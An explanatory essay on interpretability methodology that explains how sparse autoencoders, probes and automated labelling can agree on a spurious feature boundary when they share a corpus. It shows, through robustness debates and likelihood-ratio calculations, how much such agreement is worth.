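# Validating learned feature and concept boundaries when the evidence comes from one data source

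## Feature boundaries and the methods that draw them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of this work divides the network's internal activity into features, which are properties of the input that researchers think the network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing stripes. Each feature implies a boundary between inputs that count as cases of it and inputs that don't.

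Researchers usually defend a boundary by showing that several measurements agree on it. But often all the measurements rest on one data source, meaning one collection of texts or images, selected and processed in one way. An oddity in that collection can bias every measurement in the same direction, making their agreement weaker evidence about the network than it looks. Judging such evidence requires some knowledge of what the common methods do and of the different claims researchers make when they call something a boundary.

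### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small models with 512 and 1,024 activations per token at each layer, respectively.

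A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and most methods assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in that space. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near the vector for "queen". When an input has several features, the activation vector is a weighted sum, $h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$, where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly the input has it.

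There is no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but warned against settling on a definition too early. None of the three determines where a given feature ends, so a boundary needs its own evidence.

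A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. Networks can therefore represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature makes its neighbours appear slightly present too.

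How accurately a network can recover features that share a dimension depends on the data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. A positive $h$ is read as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second. This reading fails only when both are present, because $h$ is then zero, as it is when neither is present. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is 99% if $p$ is one in a hundred and 75% if $p$ is one in five. The network encodes the features the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the inputs.

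### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

If features outnumber neurons, reading the neurons one at a time will not find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network used to find directions in the first network's activations instead. It rebuilds those activations from a few active units out of many. Each unit, called a latent, is a candidate feature. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents.

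The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into latent activities $z$, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either silent or positively active. Each latent has a row in $U$, which detects it, and a column in $D$, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Training runs the original network over a corpus, collects the activations and adjusts $U$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to make this loss small:

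$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the sum of the latents' activity, weighted by the constant $\alpha$. Researchers usually fix the columns of $D$ at length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activities and stretching the columns to match. Cunningham and colleagues set $D$ to the transpose of $U$ and used no offset $c$. For one experiment they trained on about 7 million activations from the first 10,000 entries of the Pile, a large public text collection.

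Later designs mostly change what makes a latent active. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold and outputs zero below it. A TopK SAE keeps only the most active latents on each input, so whether a latent is active depends on how active the others are. In all of these designs, the loss is computed from one layer's activations and does not account for how later layers use them.

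### Probes, concept vectors and labels

A probe, by contrast, starts with a concept that somebody has already named. The researcher labels inputs by whether they have the concept, records the activations and trains a simple classifier, usually linear, to predict the label. To save compute, the researcher can skip the classifier and subtract the overall average activation from the average for inputs with the concept.

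Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this into a standard procedure for image networks. To get a vector for "striped", a researcher collects photos of striped objects and a set of random photos, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Some of their concept sets held just 30 images from a search engine. Two random sets of photos will also yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues refitted each concept against fresh random photos, typically 500 times, and kept it only if its measured influence on the network's output stayed consistent. To distinguish related textures more finely, they also fitted stripes against dots and mesh instead of random photos. The boundary therefore depends on the choice of counterexamples, and it also depends on the associations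 of the examples. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of latents with no names, so researchers use a language model, called the explainer, to name them. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, the explainer reads text on which a latent is active and writes a description. A language model then uses that description to predict the latent's activity on other text, and the description is scored by the correlation between predicted and real activity. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the explainer received 40 examples of 32 tokens each, drawn from different levels of activity, with the active tokens marked. The researchers expected this setup to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text.

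Many pipelines have relied on the examples that activate a latent most strongly. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that these were often so alike that the explainer described their shared surface pattern. It therefore gave the explainer the five strongest contexts and five random ones from the rest of the latent's active range.

### One constructed example and four claims

One of the first five latents that Cunningham and colleagues list is described as "legal terms and court case references". The description scores 0.19, so it predicts the latent's activity poorly. A hypothetical example shows one way this could happen.

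Suppose someone trains an SAE on a corpus in which nine of every ten passages of formal prose come from court opinions. One latent responds to formal prose of any kind, but its strongest examples are nearly all court opinions, so the explainer labels it "legal language". A probe trained on the same corpus to distinguish court opinions from random passages finds much the same direction, which seems to confirm the label. Even used as a detector of legal text, the latent would be right nine times in ten. Formal prose that isn't about law, such as a diplomatic letter, could expose the error, as could informal writing about law, such as a tenant's angry message about an eviction, but the corpus contains few examples of either.

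"The network has a legal-language feature" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

It can be a claim that the network represents the property along a particular vector, up to its length. High accuracy does not establish this because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a property can be readable from the activations while the directions that generate them remain unidentified. Even a single latent has two candidate directions, its row in $U$ and its column in $D$. Cunningham and colleagues tied the two together partly to remove this ambiguity. Retraining from a different random start can also change the direction.

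Once a direction is chosen, a threshold must set how far along it an input has to lie to count. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that is strongly active on apostrophes and weakly active on other punctuation, so lowering the threshold turns it from an apostrophe detector into something broader. A high threshold on the "legal language" latent might leave only court opinions, because they are the most formal texts in the data, while a low one also includes the diplomatic letter.

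A concept's boundary also separates it from neighbouring concepts. The apostrophe latent fires on only some apostrophes; other latents fire on those in "we'll" and "don't". A small SAE may have one latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, while a larger SAE has separate latents for its digits and letters. Researchers call this splitting. In the related case of absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept because a narrower latent fires instead. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in the model Gemma-2-2B that generally works well for words beginning with S but doesn't fire on "short", which has its own latent. Switching off the "short" latent sharply weakens the model's ability to name the first letter. For the legal latent, the question would be whether contracts and statutes belong to it or to neighbouring latents.

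A feature's label also implies a boundary, because its words cover some inputs and not others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a latent that separates Italian from non-Italian concepts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989 (the chance that a random Italian case activates it more strongly than a random non-Italian one). The explainer had labeled it "names of researchers and scientific authors", which describes a different boundary from the one the latent draws. The mismatch is harder to notice with "legal language", because that label, though wrong, is nearly accurate on that corpus.

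### What agreement can reflect

When an SAE, a probe and an explainer all find the same boundary, that boundary may exist in the network, or it may come from the data, as with formality and law, or from the method. If the cause is a data source they share, or a shared step in the pipeline (the chain from data to reported result), the agreement is a shared artefact, meaning an error or accidental regularity that affects several measurements alike.

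The method used to find a feature can affect where its boundary falls. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" along two directions of length 1 at right angles. The activation for a labrador is the sum of the two, a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with one latent for each feature reconstructs this vector with a total activation of 2. An SAE whose labrador latent points along the sum, with the dog latent inactive, reconstructs it equally well with a total activation of about 1.41. If the loss penalizes total activation, the second solution has the lower loss, so training tends towards a "dog" latent that ignores labradors, even though the network represents the two features separately.

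Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that, at an optimum of this loss, no latent is active only when another is also active. The proof assumes an idealised SAE with no limits on its encoder, so real SAEs could deviate. Dorrell checked an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents (about 14 million pairs), no pair broke the rule on OpenWebText or English Wikipedia. Some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words, rare in English, fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

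Tidy, non-overlapping latents are weak evidence about the network's structure, because the loss used to learn them would produce them on the training corpus anyway. The separation broke down when the text changed, even though the network was the same.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In early 2025, interpretability researchers raised the broader objection that methods that decompose a single layer's activations are likely to find features of the activations (which describe their statistical structure) rather than features of the model (the units it uses in its computation).

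A network might receive two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treat them as unrelated. If every data point lies on some complicated curve, the activations will trace a curve too, and an SAE will find latents for its different stretches. These latents reflect real structure in the data, but the network doesn't use that structure. By-products of computation cause a similar problem. For example, ten ReLU neurons can jointly approximate $x^2$ for a next layer that uses only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. The activations alone don't show which direction that is. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to changes in the activations, can reveal it, but they already contain information about the next layer.

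Something similar happens in trained networks. In a comparison that Shi and colleagues review, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE whose training also took account of the network's output and later activations used two. Scrambling that direction at every position after the first token barely changed the network's output.

The strongest case for the objection is a network that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", with two active on every input, or it could learn one latent per combination, with one active. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly. As in the labrador example, the first takes 2 units of activity and the second takes 1.41. The SAE will therefore tend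 to learn combinations such as "blue square", which the network's later layers never use as units.

Sparsity sometimes favours separate latents over combined ones. If each side has nine options and three are active on each side, separate latents need 6 active units and combined ones need 9, so the SAE would keep the two sides apart. The network might still be using the 81 combinations, because the sparsest description of the activations need not be the one the network computes with.

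One answer from defenders of SAEs was that little is lost. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red in that world, so their combined effect on later layers is the effect of red, and anyone who wants to know what information the network holds can learn it from them. Critics responded that the raw neurons also hold all the information, without any reconstruction error, and that if researchers must study the later layers to regroup the latents, that study is what finds the features. Both sides seem right, but about different questions. An SAE can be a good guide to which concepts are present and still be poor evidence that the network draws a boundary around "blue square".

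The activations alone can show that the space splits into colour and shape, but not whether any later layer relies on that split. A more promising suggestion is to change the activations along a candidate direction and observe the output. This identifies directions the network doesn't use, but it is less reliable for distinguishing the network's own direction from one close to it, because nobody knows in advance exactly what the right response would look like. Decomposing several layers together only partly helps, because a layer that just rotates an unused curve in the activations passes it on intact.

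The critics did not claim their argument was conclusive, and a single layer remains a sensible place to start. But the reassuring answer about regrouping, which works for coloured shapes because all four combinations occur, is not available for the "legal language" latent. If the red squares and blue circles were removed from the data, colour and shape would become one variable. No SAE or probe fitted to the remaining activations could separate them, even if the network's later layers treat them quite differently. A corpus whose formal prose is nine-tenths court opinions is close to this case, because most of its formal writing is also legal writing.

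## Listing what the measurements have in common

A corpus with too much court text can skew every measurement that uses it. So before deciding how much agreement between measurements counts as evidence, a researcher should write down the exact claim and then list what each measurement relied on.

"The network has a legal-language feature" is too vague because it doesn't specify which inputs would count against it. A better sentence for the hypothetical latent is: "At layer 12 of this network, latent 4,071 is active on text about law, whatever its style, and inactive on formal text about anything else." This identifies the network, layer and unit, and also gives the nearest cases outside the boundary, which most such claims omit.

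### The table of shared items

Suppose four measurements seem to support that sentence. The first is the SAE latent with its label, the second is a probe that separates court opinions from random passages, and the third is a latent from a second SAE that points in nearly the same direction as the first latent. The fourth is a steering test, in which the researcher adds the first latent's direction to the network's activations while it generates text, and the text sounds more legal. The table has a row for each measurement and a column for each thing it could share with the others.

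| Measurement | Network | Layer | Corpus | Tokens | Training objective | Random start | Matching rule | Explainer | Scorer | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | N | 12 | Court-heavy | First billion | Sparse reconstruction | Seed 1 | None | Model A | Model B | Researcher R picks latent |
| Probe | N | 12 | Court-heavy | 2,000 passages | Classification | None | Cosine above 0.7 | None | Held-out accuracy | R labels passages |
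| Second SAE | N | 12 | Court-heavy | First billion | Sparse reconstruction | Seed 2 | Cosine above 0.7 | Model A | Model B | R checks match |
| Steering test | N | 12 | Court-heavy | 50 prompts | From SAE latent | From SAE latent | None | From SAE latent | Model B | R reads samples |

The matching rule determines when two directions count as the same. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

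Two kinds of entry are easy to get wrong. The steering test trains nothing itself, but its middle columns still need entries because it uses a direction from the first SAE, and any error in that SAE's training carries over. The probe's held-out passages are new tokens from the same corpus, so they guard against memorised examples but not against effects of the corpus's mix of court opinions and other formal prose.

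All four rows use the same network and layer, which is appropriate because the claim is about that layer. They also use the same corpus and the same human reader, although the claim isn't about either of them. The second SAE is some evidence that the latent isn't an accident of seed 1, and the probe is some evidence that the sparsity penalty didn't create the direction. But nothing in the table is evidence against the possibility that the latent detects formality.

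A good score may not settle which concept a latent represents either. In a small language model, Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found a latent whose description mentions words common "in formal and legal language". A language model using that description distinguished examples that activated the latent from those that didn't with 91% accuracy. The description covers both formality and law, so the score fits either reading. They chose this latent as an example of one that a second SAE, trained with a different seed, had missed. Its assigned partner in the second SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.27.

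### Why different methods can fail together

An SAE is trained without labels and a probe with them, but their errors may still be correlated if both rely on the same mix of texts. If the SAE latent turns out to be a formality detector, the researcher should therefore doubt the probe too.

Pearl (2004), in *Robustness of Causal Claims*, worked out when a second estimate really corroborates a first. Pearl's example is a chain of three variables. For illustration, let tutoring $x$ affect exam marks $y$, which in turn affect later wages $z$:

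$$y = bx + e_y, \qquad z = cy + e_z$$

The $e$ terms stand for all other influences. We can estimate $b$, the effect of tutoring on marks, by the slope of marks on tutoring, $R_{yx}$, or by the slope of wages on tutoring divided by the slope of wages on marks, $R_{zx}/R_{zy}$. Suppose richer families buy more tutoring and their children would have had better marks without it. If an hour of tutoring adds 2 marks and the link with wealth adds 1 to the slope, the first estimate is 3. As long as wealth affects wages only through marks, the second is $3c/c$, which is also 3. The estimates agree, but both are 1 too high. The second relies on every assumption behind the first, including the false one that nothing else links tutoring and marks, and on further assumptions as well.

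However, a researcher can estimate the effect of marks on wages, $c$, in two ways. The first is to compare children with equal tutoring, which requires that no hidden cause affects both marks and wages. The second is to compute $R_{zx}/R_{yx}$, which allows for such a cause but requires that tutoring affects wages only through marks. Neither set of assumptions contains the other, so if the two estimates agree, $c$ would be wrong only by an unlikely coincidence. But both estimates also require that the effects are linear and run in the stated order.

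As evidence for the label "legal language", the SAE latent and the steering test are like the two estimates of $b$. If the latent's direction mixes formality and law, the steering test pushes the network along the same mixture, and Model B may well rate the result as more legal. The test does support the claim that moving along this direction changes what the network writes. A researcher who changes the claim therefore has to go through the table again.

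### The dispute over robustness

Philosophers of science call a result robust when several diverse methods produce it, but they disagree about what that proves. The modern discussion began in 1966 with the population biologist Richard Levins, who worried that results might come from the false simplifications in biological models. He proposed studying one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they lead to the same result, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that the result is less likely to come from any one model's simplifications.

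William Wimsatt later calculated that if each of $n$ methods has a probability $p_0$ of being misleading, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are misleading is $p_0^n$. For example, three independent methods that each fail one time in five would all fail together one time in 125. If the methods' errors are related, using several methods helps less and may not help at all.

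In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that Levins's models are not independent, since they share an assumption by design. If that assumption is false, the models may all give the same wrong answer. Orzack and Sober thought a shared prediction was trustworthy only if one of the models was known to be true. They also called the method a nonempirical form of confirmation, because comparing models with each other adds no observations.

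Weisberg answered them in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). He argued, according to Doboszewski and Elder's summary in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), that modellers don't choose their common framework blindly, because it already has some empirical support. That seems a fair defence of predator-prey models. For the four measurements of legal language, it supports one shared assumption better than another. Researchers have separate evidence that networks represent some properties as directions. But the measurements also assume that this corpus contains enough formal writing on other subjects, which is false because of how the corpus was built.

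Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* abandons independence as the standard. Its main example is Robert Brown, the botanist who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown first suspected something peculiar to that plant, then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants. Powdered minerals moved too, so the cause couldn't be a vital force in living matter. These experiments had much in common, including the water and the way of suspending the grains, and either could have caused a spurious motion every time. Testing minerals was still useful because it ruled out an explanation that more tests on pollen could not.

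On Schupbach's account, a new measurement helps when the claim predicts that the result will persist, a specific rival explanation predicts that it won't, and no earlier measurement has ruled out that rival. This is easier to apply than Wimsatt's condition, because a researcher can name a rival without knowing how all the errors are related. It also allows the measurements to have a lot in common, provided that what they share isn't the rival explanation being tested.

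In a 2025 paper, McLoone, Orzack and Sober argue that deriving a result from yet another model only establishes a logical truth, which shouldn't change an ideal reasoner's beliefs. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers don't know in advance everything their models imply. Lehtinen also separates models from experiments, where the repeated result is itself empirical evidence. Measurements of features mostly belong with experiments, since they are taken from the activations of a real network. The "nonempirical" half of Orzack and Sober's objection therefore has little force against them, but the half about shared false assumptions applies in full.

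One of Lehtinen's criticisms of Schupbach is that his formal treatment assumes that if the claim is true, the new measurement is almost certain to confirm it. In practice, a probe on a new corpus could miss a real legal-language feature because the corpus has too few legal texts. Failing to find the boundary again is therefore weaker evidence against it than Schupbach's treatment implies.

### Several images from one set of observations

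The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a group of radio observatories around the world that work together as one instrument. In April 2017 it observed M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87, on four days. No other instrument could resolve the black hole. The observatories capture only scattered parts of the information in a full image, so infinitely many images fit the data, and every imaging method needs further assumptions to choose one. The astronomers therefore had to show that the image hadn't come from those assumptions.

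*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes how four teams, forbidden to communicate, each made an image from the same preliminary data. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, the traditional method, which builds up an image from bright points. The other two mainly searched for an image that fitted the data and also scored well on properties such as smoothness. All four produced a ring about 40 microarcseconds across and brighter in the south. The images differed in the ring's thickness and in how the brightness varied around it, so the astronomers did not rely on those details.

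The second stage replaced the teams' judgement with a search through settings. The astronomers simulated what the telescope would have recorded from a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs. They tried to recover each shape with three software pipelines, testing 1,008 combinations of settings in the first, 37,500 in the second and 10,800 in the third. Only 30, 1,572 and 529 combinations, respectively, did well enough to keep. With its best settings, each pipeline again produced the ring from the real data. For the published image, the astronomers blurred the two sharper results to match the third and averaged all three, which removed detail that only some of the pipelines supported.

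This agreement rules out one team's expectations, the quirks of one algorithm and a lucky choice of settings as explanations for the ring. The pipelines also don't turn everything into a ring, since they recovered the disc as a disc. Doboszewski and Elder found only one assumption built into all three pipelines, about the total brightness of the central region.

But an error already in the recordings would have reached every pipeline. The astronomers reduced that risk by comparing days and frequency bands, varying the calibration and leaving out individual observatories, but no second array existed for comparison. Separating the teams also had limits. Doboszewski and Elder point out that members with similar training might make similar choices, and that an experienced astronomer could already see signs of a ring in the calibrated data.

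The historian of science Galina Weinstein has argued that agreement among these pipelines shows little, because the one correct method might be a fourth that produces no shadow. Doboszewski and Elder reply that an imaging algorithm is more like a part of the telescope than a true or false picture of a black hole, and that several imperfect instruments can all be reliable. Their reply is convincing here largely because the astronomers had tested the pipelines on sources whose shape they knew. It applies less well to SAEs, because for most language models nobody has a list of the true features to test against, and because two SAEs with the same loss differ much less than CLEAN and its competing methods do.

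### Features matched across layers from one random seed

Gemma Scope (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, and it covers every layer of the two smaller models. Nearly all the SAEs were trained on text from the same distribution, with the same learning rate.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used the collection to test whether features persist from one layer to the next. Their method pairs each latent at one layer with exactly one latent at another to minimize the overall difference between the SAEs' weights. They used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the descriptions GPT-4o had written for the two latents in each pair meant the same. Almost no pairs were rated as matching in the early layers, and more were from about the tenth layer on. From there, similarity declined gradually but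 stayed substantial for about five layers.

Both SAEs in every comparison were trained on the same kind of text, so a table of shared items would list the corpus for every comparison. The method is called data-free because its matching step needs no text. The explainer and the judge are also the same throughout.

Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had also started from the same random seed. They concluded that the cross-layer matches probably depend on the shared seed, though they did not test this.

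An SAE's latents start with random directions, which training gradually adjusts. If two SAEs have the same size and seed, latent 500 should start with the same direction in both, and some of that similarity could survive training. Suppose both latents end with a cosine of $r$ to their shared starting direction and have nothing else in common. The cosine between them is then $r^2$, so an $r$ of 0.5 gives 0.25. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a little remaining similarity from the shared start would make the two latents look related.

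The seed could also influence which features the SAEs learn. Often several sets of latents reconstruct the activations about equally well, such as separate latents for colour and shape or one for each combination, and the random start helps determine which set training reaches. Activations at neighbouring layers are similar, so two SAEs with the same start could learn the same set, and their latents would match even if nothing in the network favoured that set. This is a serious possibility because, in Paulo and Belrose's own experiments on one layer of a small model, just 42% of latents had a match when only the seed changed.

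The evidence from Gemma 2 is mixed. When Balagansky and colleagues paired latents by their number, the weights differed a great deal, so the common start evidently did not keep most latents in place. The early layers had the same seed as the rest but produced almost no matching descriptions, so the seed alone isn't enough. They also tested skipping a layer by translating its latents into the matched latents of the next. Beyond the tenth layer this barely worsened the model's predictions, so those matches can't just be leftovers from the random start. But the two SAEs could still have made the same arbitrary choice of features, since the test would give the same result if they had. Reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching also worked about as well in those layers.

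A quick check using the released weights is to count the matched pairs in which both latents have the same index number. Chance alone would produce about one such pair in a full matching of 16,384 latents, so hundreds would suggest an effect of the shared random seed. Retraining one layer's SAE from a new seed and repeating the matching would settle the question.

A table can only list what its author knows about, and here a crucial entry came from a private conversation. Gueguen (2022), in *A Crack in the Track of the Hubble Constant*, makes a similar complaint about measurements of how fast the universe is expanding. In 2019, several new techniques gave values close to an established one, and many cosmologists concluded that no common error could explain them all. One of the new techniques used the same ladder of distances as the established one, but with a different type of star. The first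 step of such ladders is their largest source of systematic error. Two other techniques didn't use the ladder, so their agreement is stronger evidence. Gueguen argues that even so, researchers have to search for unknown errors before they appeal to agreement. For an SAE, that means reading the training code and asking the people who ran it, as Paulo and Belrose did.

### Choosing the next measurement

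Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped membrane that biologists named the mesosome. Schupbach recounts that it turned out to be an artifact of how they had prepared the samples, which they discovered by changing the preparation. More pictures of samples prepared the same way would have kept showing mesosomes, however good the microscope.

By the same reasoning, the next measurement should change the shared item most likely to produce the boundary by itself. To find that item, the researcher takes each column in which the entries agree and asks whether the shared item alone could have produced all the results in the table if the network had no such boundary.

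The corpus could clearly explain why all four measurements support the label "legal language". Its formal prose is nearly all legal, so a detector for formality alone would pass all four. The human reader is a less likely explanation, because one person's expectations could affect the choice of latent and the probe's labels but not the direction that the second SAE learned. Training an SAE with a third seed would be the easiest check to add, but it would mostly test whether the result depends on the seed, which the second SAE has already made less likely.

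So the next measurement should keep the same latent, threshold and scoring but use different text, such as the diplomatic letter and the tenant's angry message about an eviction. If the latent follows law, it should be active on the tenant's message and inactive on the letter, and if it follows formality, the reverse should happen. A few texts of each kind would be more informative than another billion tokens from the old corpus.

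Changing one item at a time helps when a disagreement would be hard to interpret. If the researcher also switches to another layer and the latent's counterpart there fails on the tenant's message, either the new text or the new layer could explain the failure. Changing several items at once is more efficient when the researcher expects agreement, because one success is then evidence against several rival explanations. If the most suspicious item can't change, as with the EHT's single array, its column stays in the table as a condition on the claim.

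## Calculating how much an agreement is worth

The value of the agreement between the four measurements of "legal language" depends on how likely their common corpus, or something else they share, was to produce it anyway. A researcher who can estimate that probability, even roughly, can calculate how much the agreement is worth.

The calculation gives a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the boundary is real divided by its probability if it is not. The odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. If a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the latent detects law and not just formality, the odds are 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises them to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

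### The effect of a shared artefact

Suppose $k$ measurements all show the boundary. Each shows it with probability $a$ if it is real and $b$ if it isn't. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is $a^k/b^k$. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the ratio is 9 for one measurement, 81 for two and 729 for three.

Now suppose there is a probability $s$ that a shared artefact makes every measurement report the boundary, whether or not it is real. The measurements can then be unanimous in two ways. Either the artefact is present, or it is absent (probability $1-s$) and each measurement reports the boundary by itself. Adding the two probabilities, once for a real boundary and once for an unreal one, gives

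$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{s + (1-s)a^k}{s + (1-s)b^k}$$

If $s$ is 0.1, one measurement gives a ratio of 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8, and two give 0.829/0.109, or about 7.6. The table shows the ratio for other values of $s$, still with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$.

| Chance of a shared artefact | 1 measurement | 2 measurements | 3 measurements | 5 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 81 | 729 | 59,049 |
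| 0.01 | 8.3 | 41 | 67 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

For the researcher who started at 10%, three independent measurements would raise the probability to 99%. A one-in-ten chance of an artefact reduces that figure to 45%.

The numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least $s$, so the ratio is at most $1/s$, which is 10 when $s$ is 0.1. If the measurements never miss a real boundary ($a = 1$), the ratio rises towards that limit as measurements are added, from 5.3 with one to 9.2 with two and 9.9 with three.

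If $a$ is below 1, the ratio eventually falls as positive reports accumulate, because good measurements sometimes miss a real boundary and a long unanimous run becomes less and less likely without an artefact. After two positive reports with $s$ at 0.1, a third has a probability of 91.2% if the boundary is real. If it isn't real, the probability is 92.6%, because the first two reports were probably due to the artefact, which would also produce the third. The third report is therefore very slight evidence against the boundary.

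*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same reversal in police line-ups. The paper used experiments in which witnesses picked a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent one 13% of the time. It then assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper connects this to a rule in the Talmud, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict.

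Another of their examples has $a = 1$. A common computer test for prime numbers always accepts a prime and accepts a non-prime in at most one round out of four. After 64 rounds, the chance of wrongly accepting a non-prime should be at most $2^{-128}$. But the chance that a memory error will make the program accept every number is about $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ over a month. The test's own error rate falls below that after about 21 rounds, so the other 43 rounds add almost nothing.

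### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that an artefact makes every measurement show the boundary, which has the odd consequence that a single negative result proves there is no artefact. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, two positive results out of three give a ratio of 9, which is more than the 7.5 for three out of three. Real artefacts rarely affect every measurement. If the artefact makes each measurement show the boundary 95% of the time, three out of three gives 8.6 and two out of three gives 6.1. A researcher shouldn't treat one failed replication as strengthening the case for the boundary unless there is reason to think that an artefact would have prevented the failure.

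The formula also assumes that the artefact is equally likely whether or not the boundary is real. That may be wrong for "legal language", since a network trained on texts where law and formality coincide might not learn to separate them. If the chance of an artefact is 5% when the boundary is real and 15% when it isn't, three unanimous reports give a ratio of 4.9 instead of 7.5.

The formula assumes that, when there is no artefact, the measurements are independent given the truth. This assumption fails more often than it seems. Classically, a large enough jury of independent, competent jurors is almost certain to be right, but Dietrich and List (2004) point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real jurors all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors mostly makes it more certain that the jury will be misled. In the formula,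 $s$ covers the chance that the corpus misleads all the measurements, but the formula leaves out anything that would mislead only some of them.

Comparisons with networks that lack the claimed structure can help to estimate $s$. Until those comparisons are made, a researcher can usefully calculate the ratio for several values of $s$. If the conclusion holds at $s = 0.01$ but not at $s = 0.1$, the argument depends on how well the researcher has ruled out an artefact, and further measurements on the same corpus won't help much.

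One measurement on each of two data sources gives $4.8 \times 4.8$, or about 23, which is three times as much as two measurements on one source. Multiplying is valid only if artefacts in the two sources are independent. Two web corpora that include the same collection of court opinions would not meet this condition.

### The effective number of measurements

Often no single artefact affects everything, but the measurements tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. The effective number of measurements summarises this looser dependence. Suppose each of $k$ measurements has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The average of the errors has variance $\sigma^2[1+(k-1)r]/k$, while the average of $n$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

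$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Ten measurements with an error correlation of $r = 0.5$ therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent measurements. The effective number stays below $1/r$, which is 2 here, however many measurements the researcher adds.

Most of the recent estimates of $r$ come from studies of language models used as judges, which are relevant because language models also label and score features. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would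 have been right on 99.99%. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

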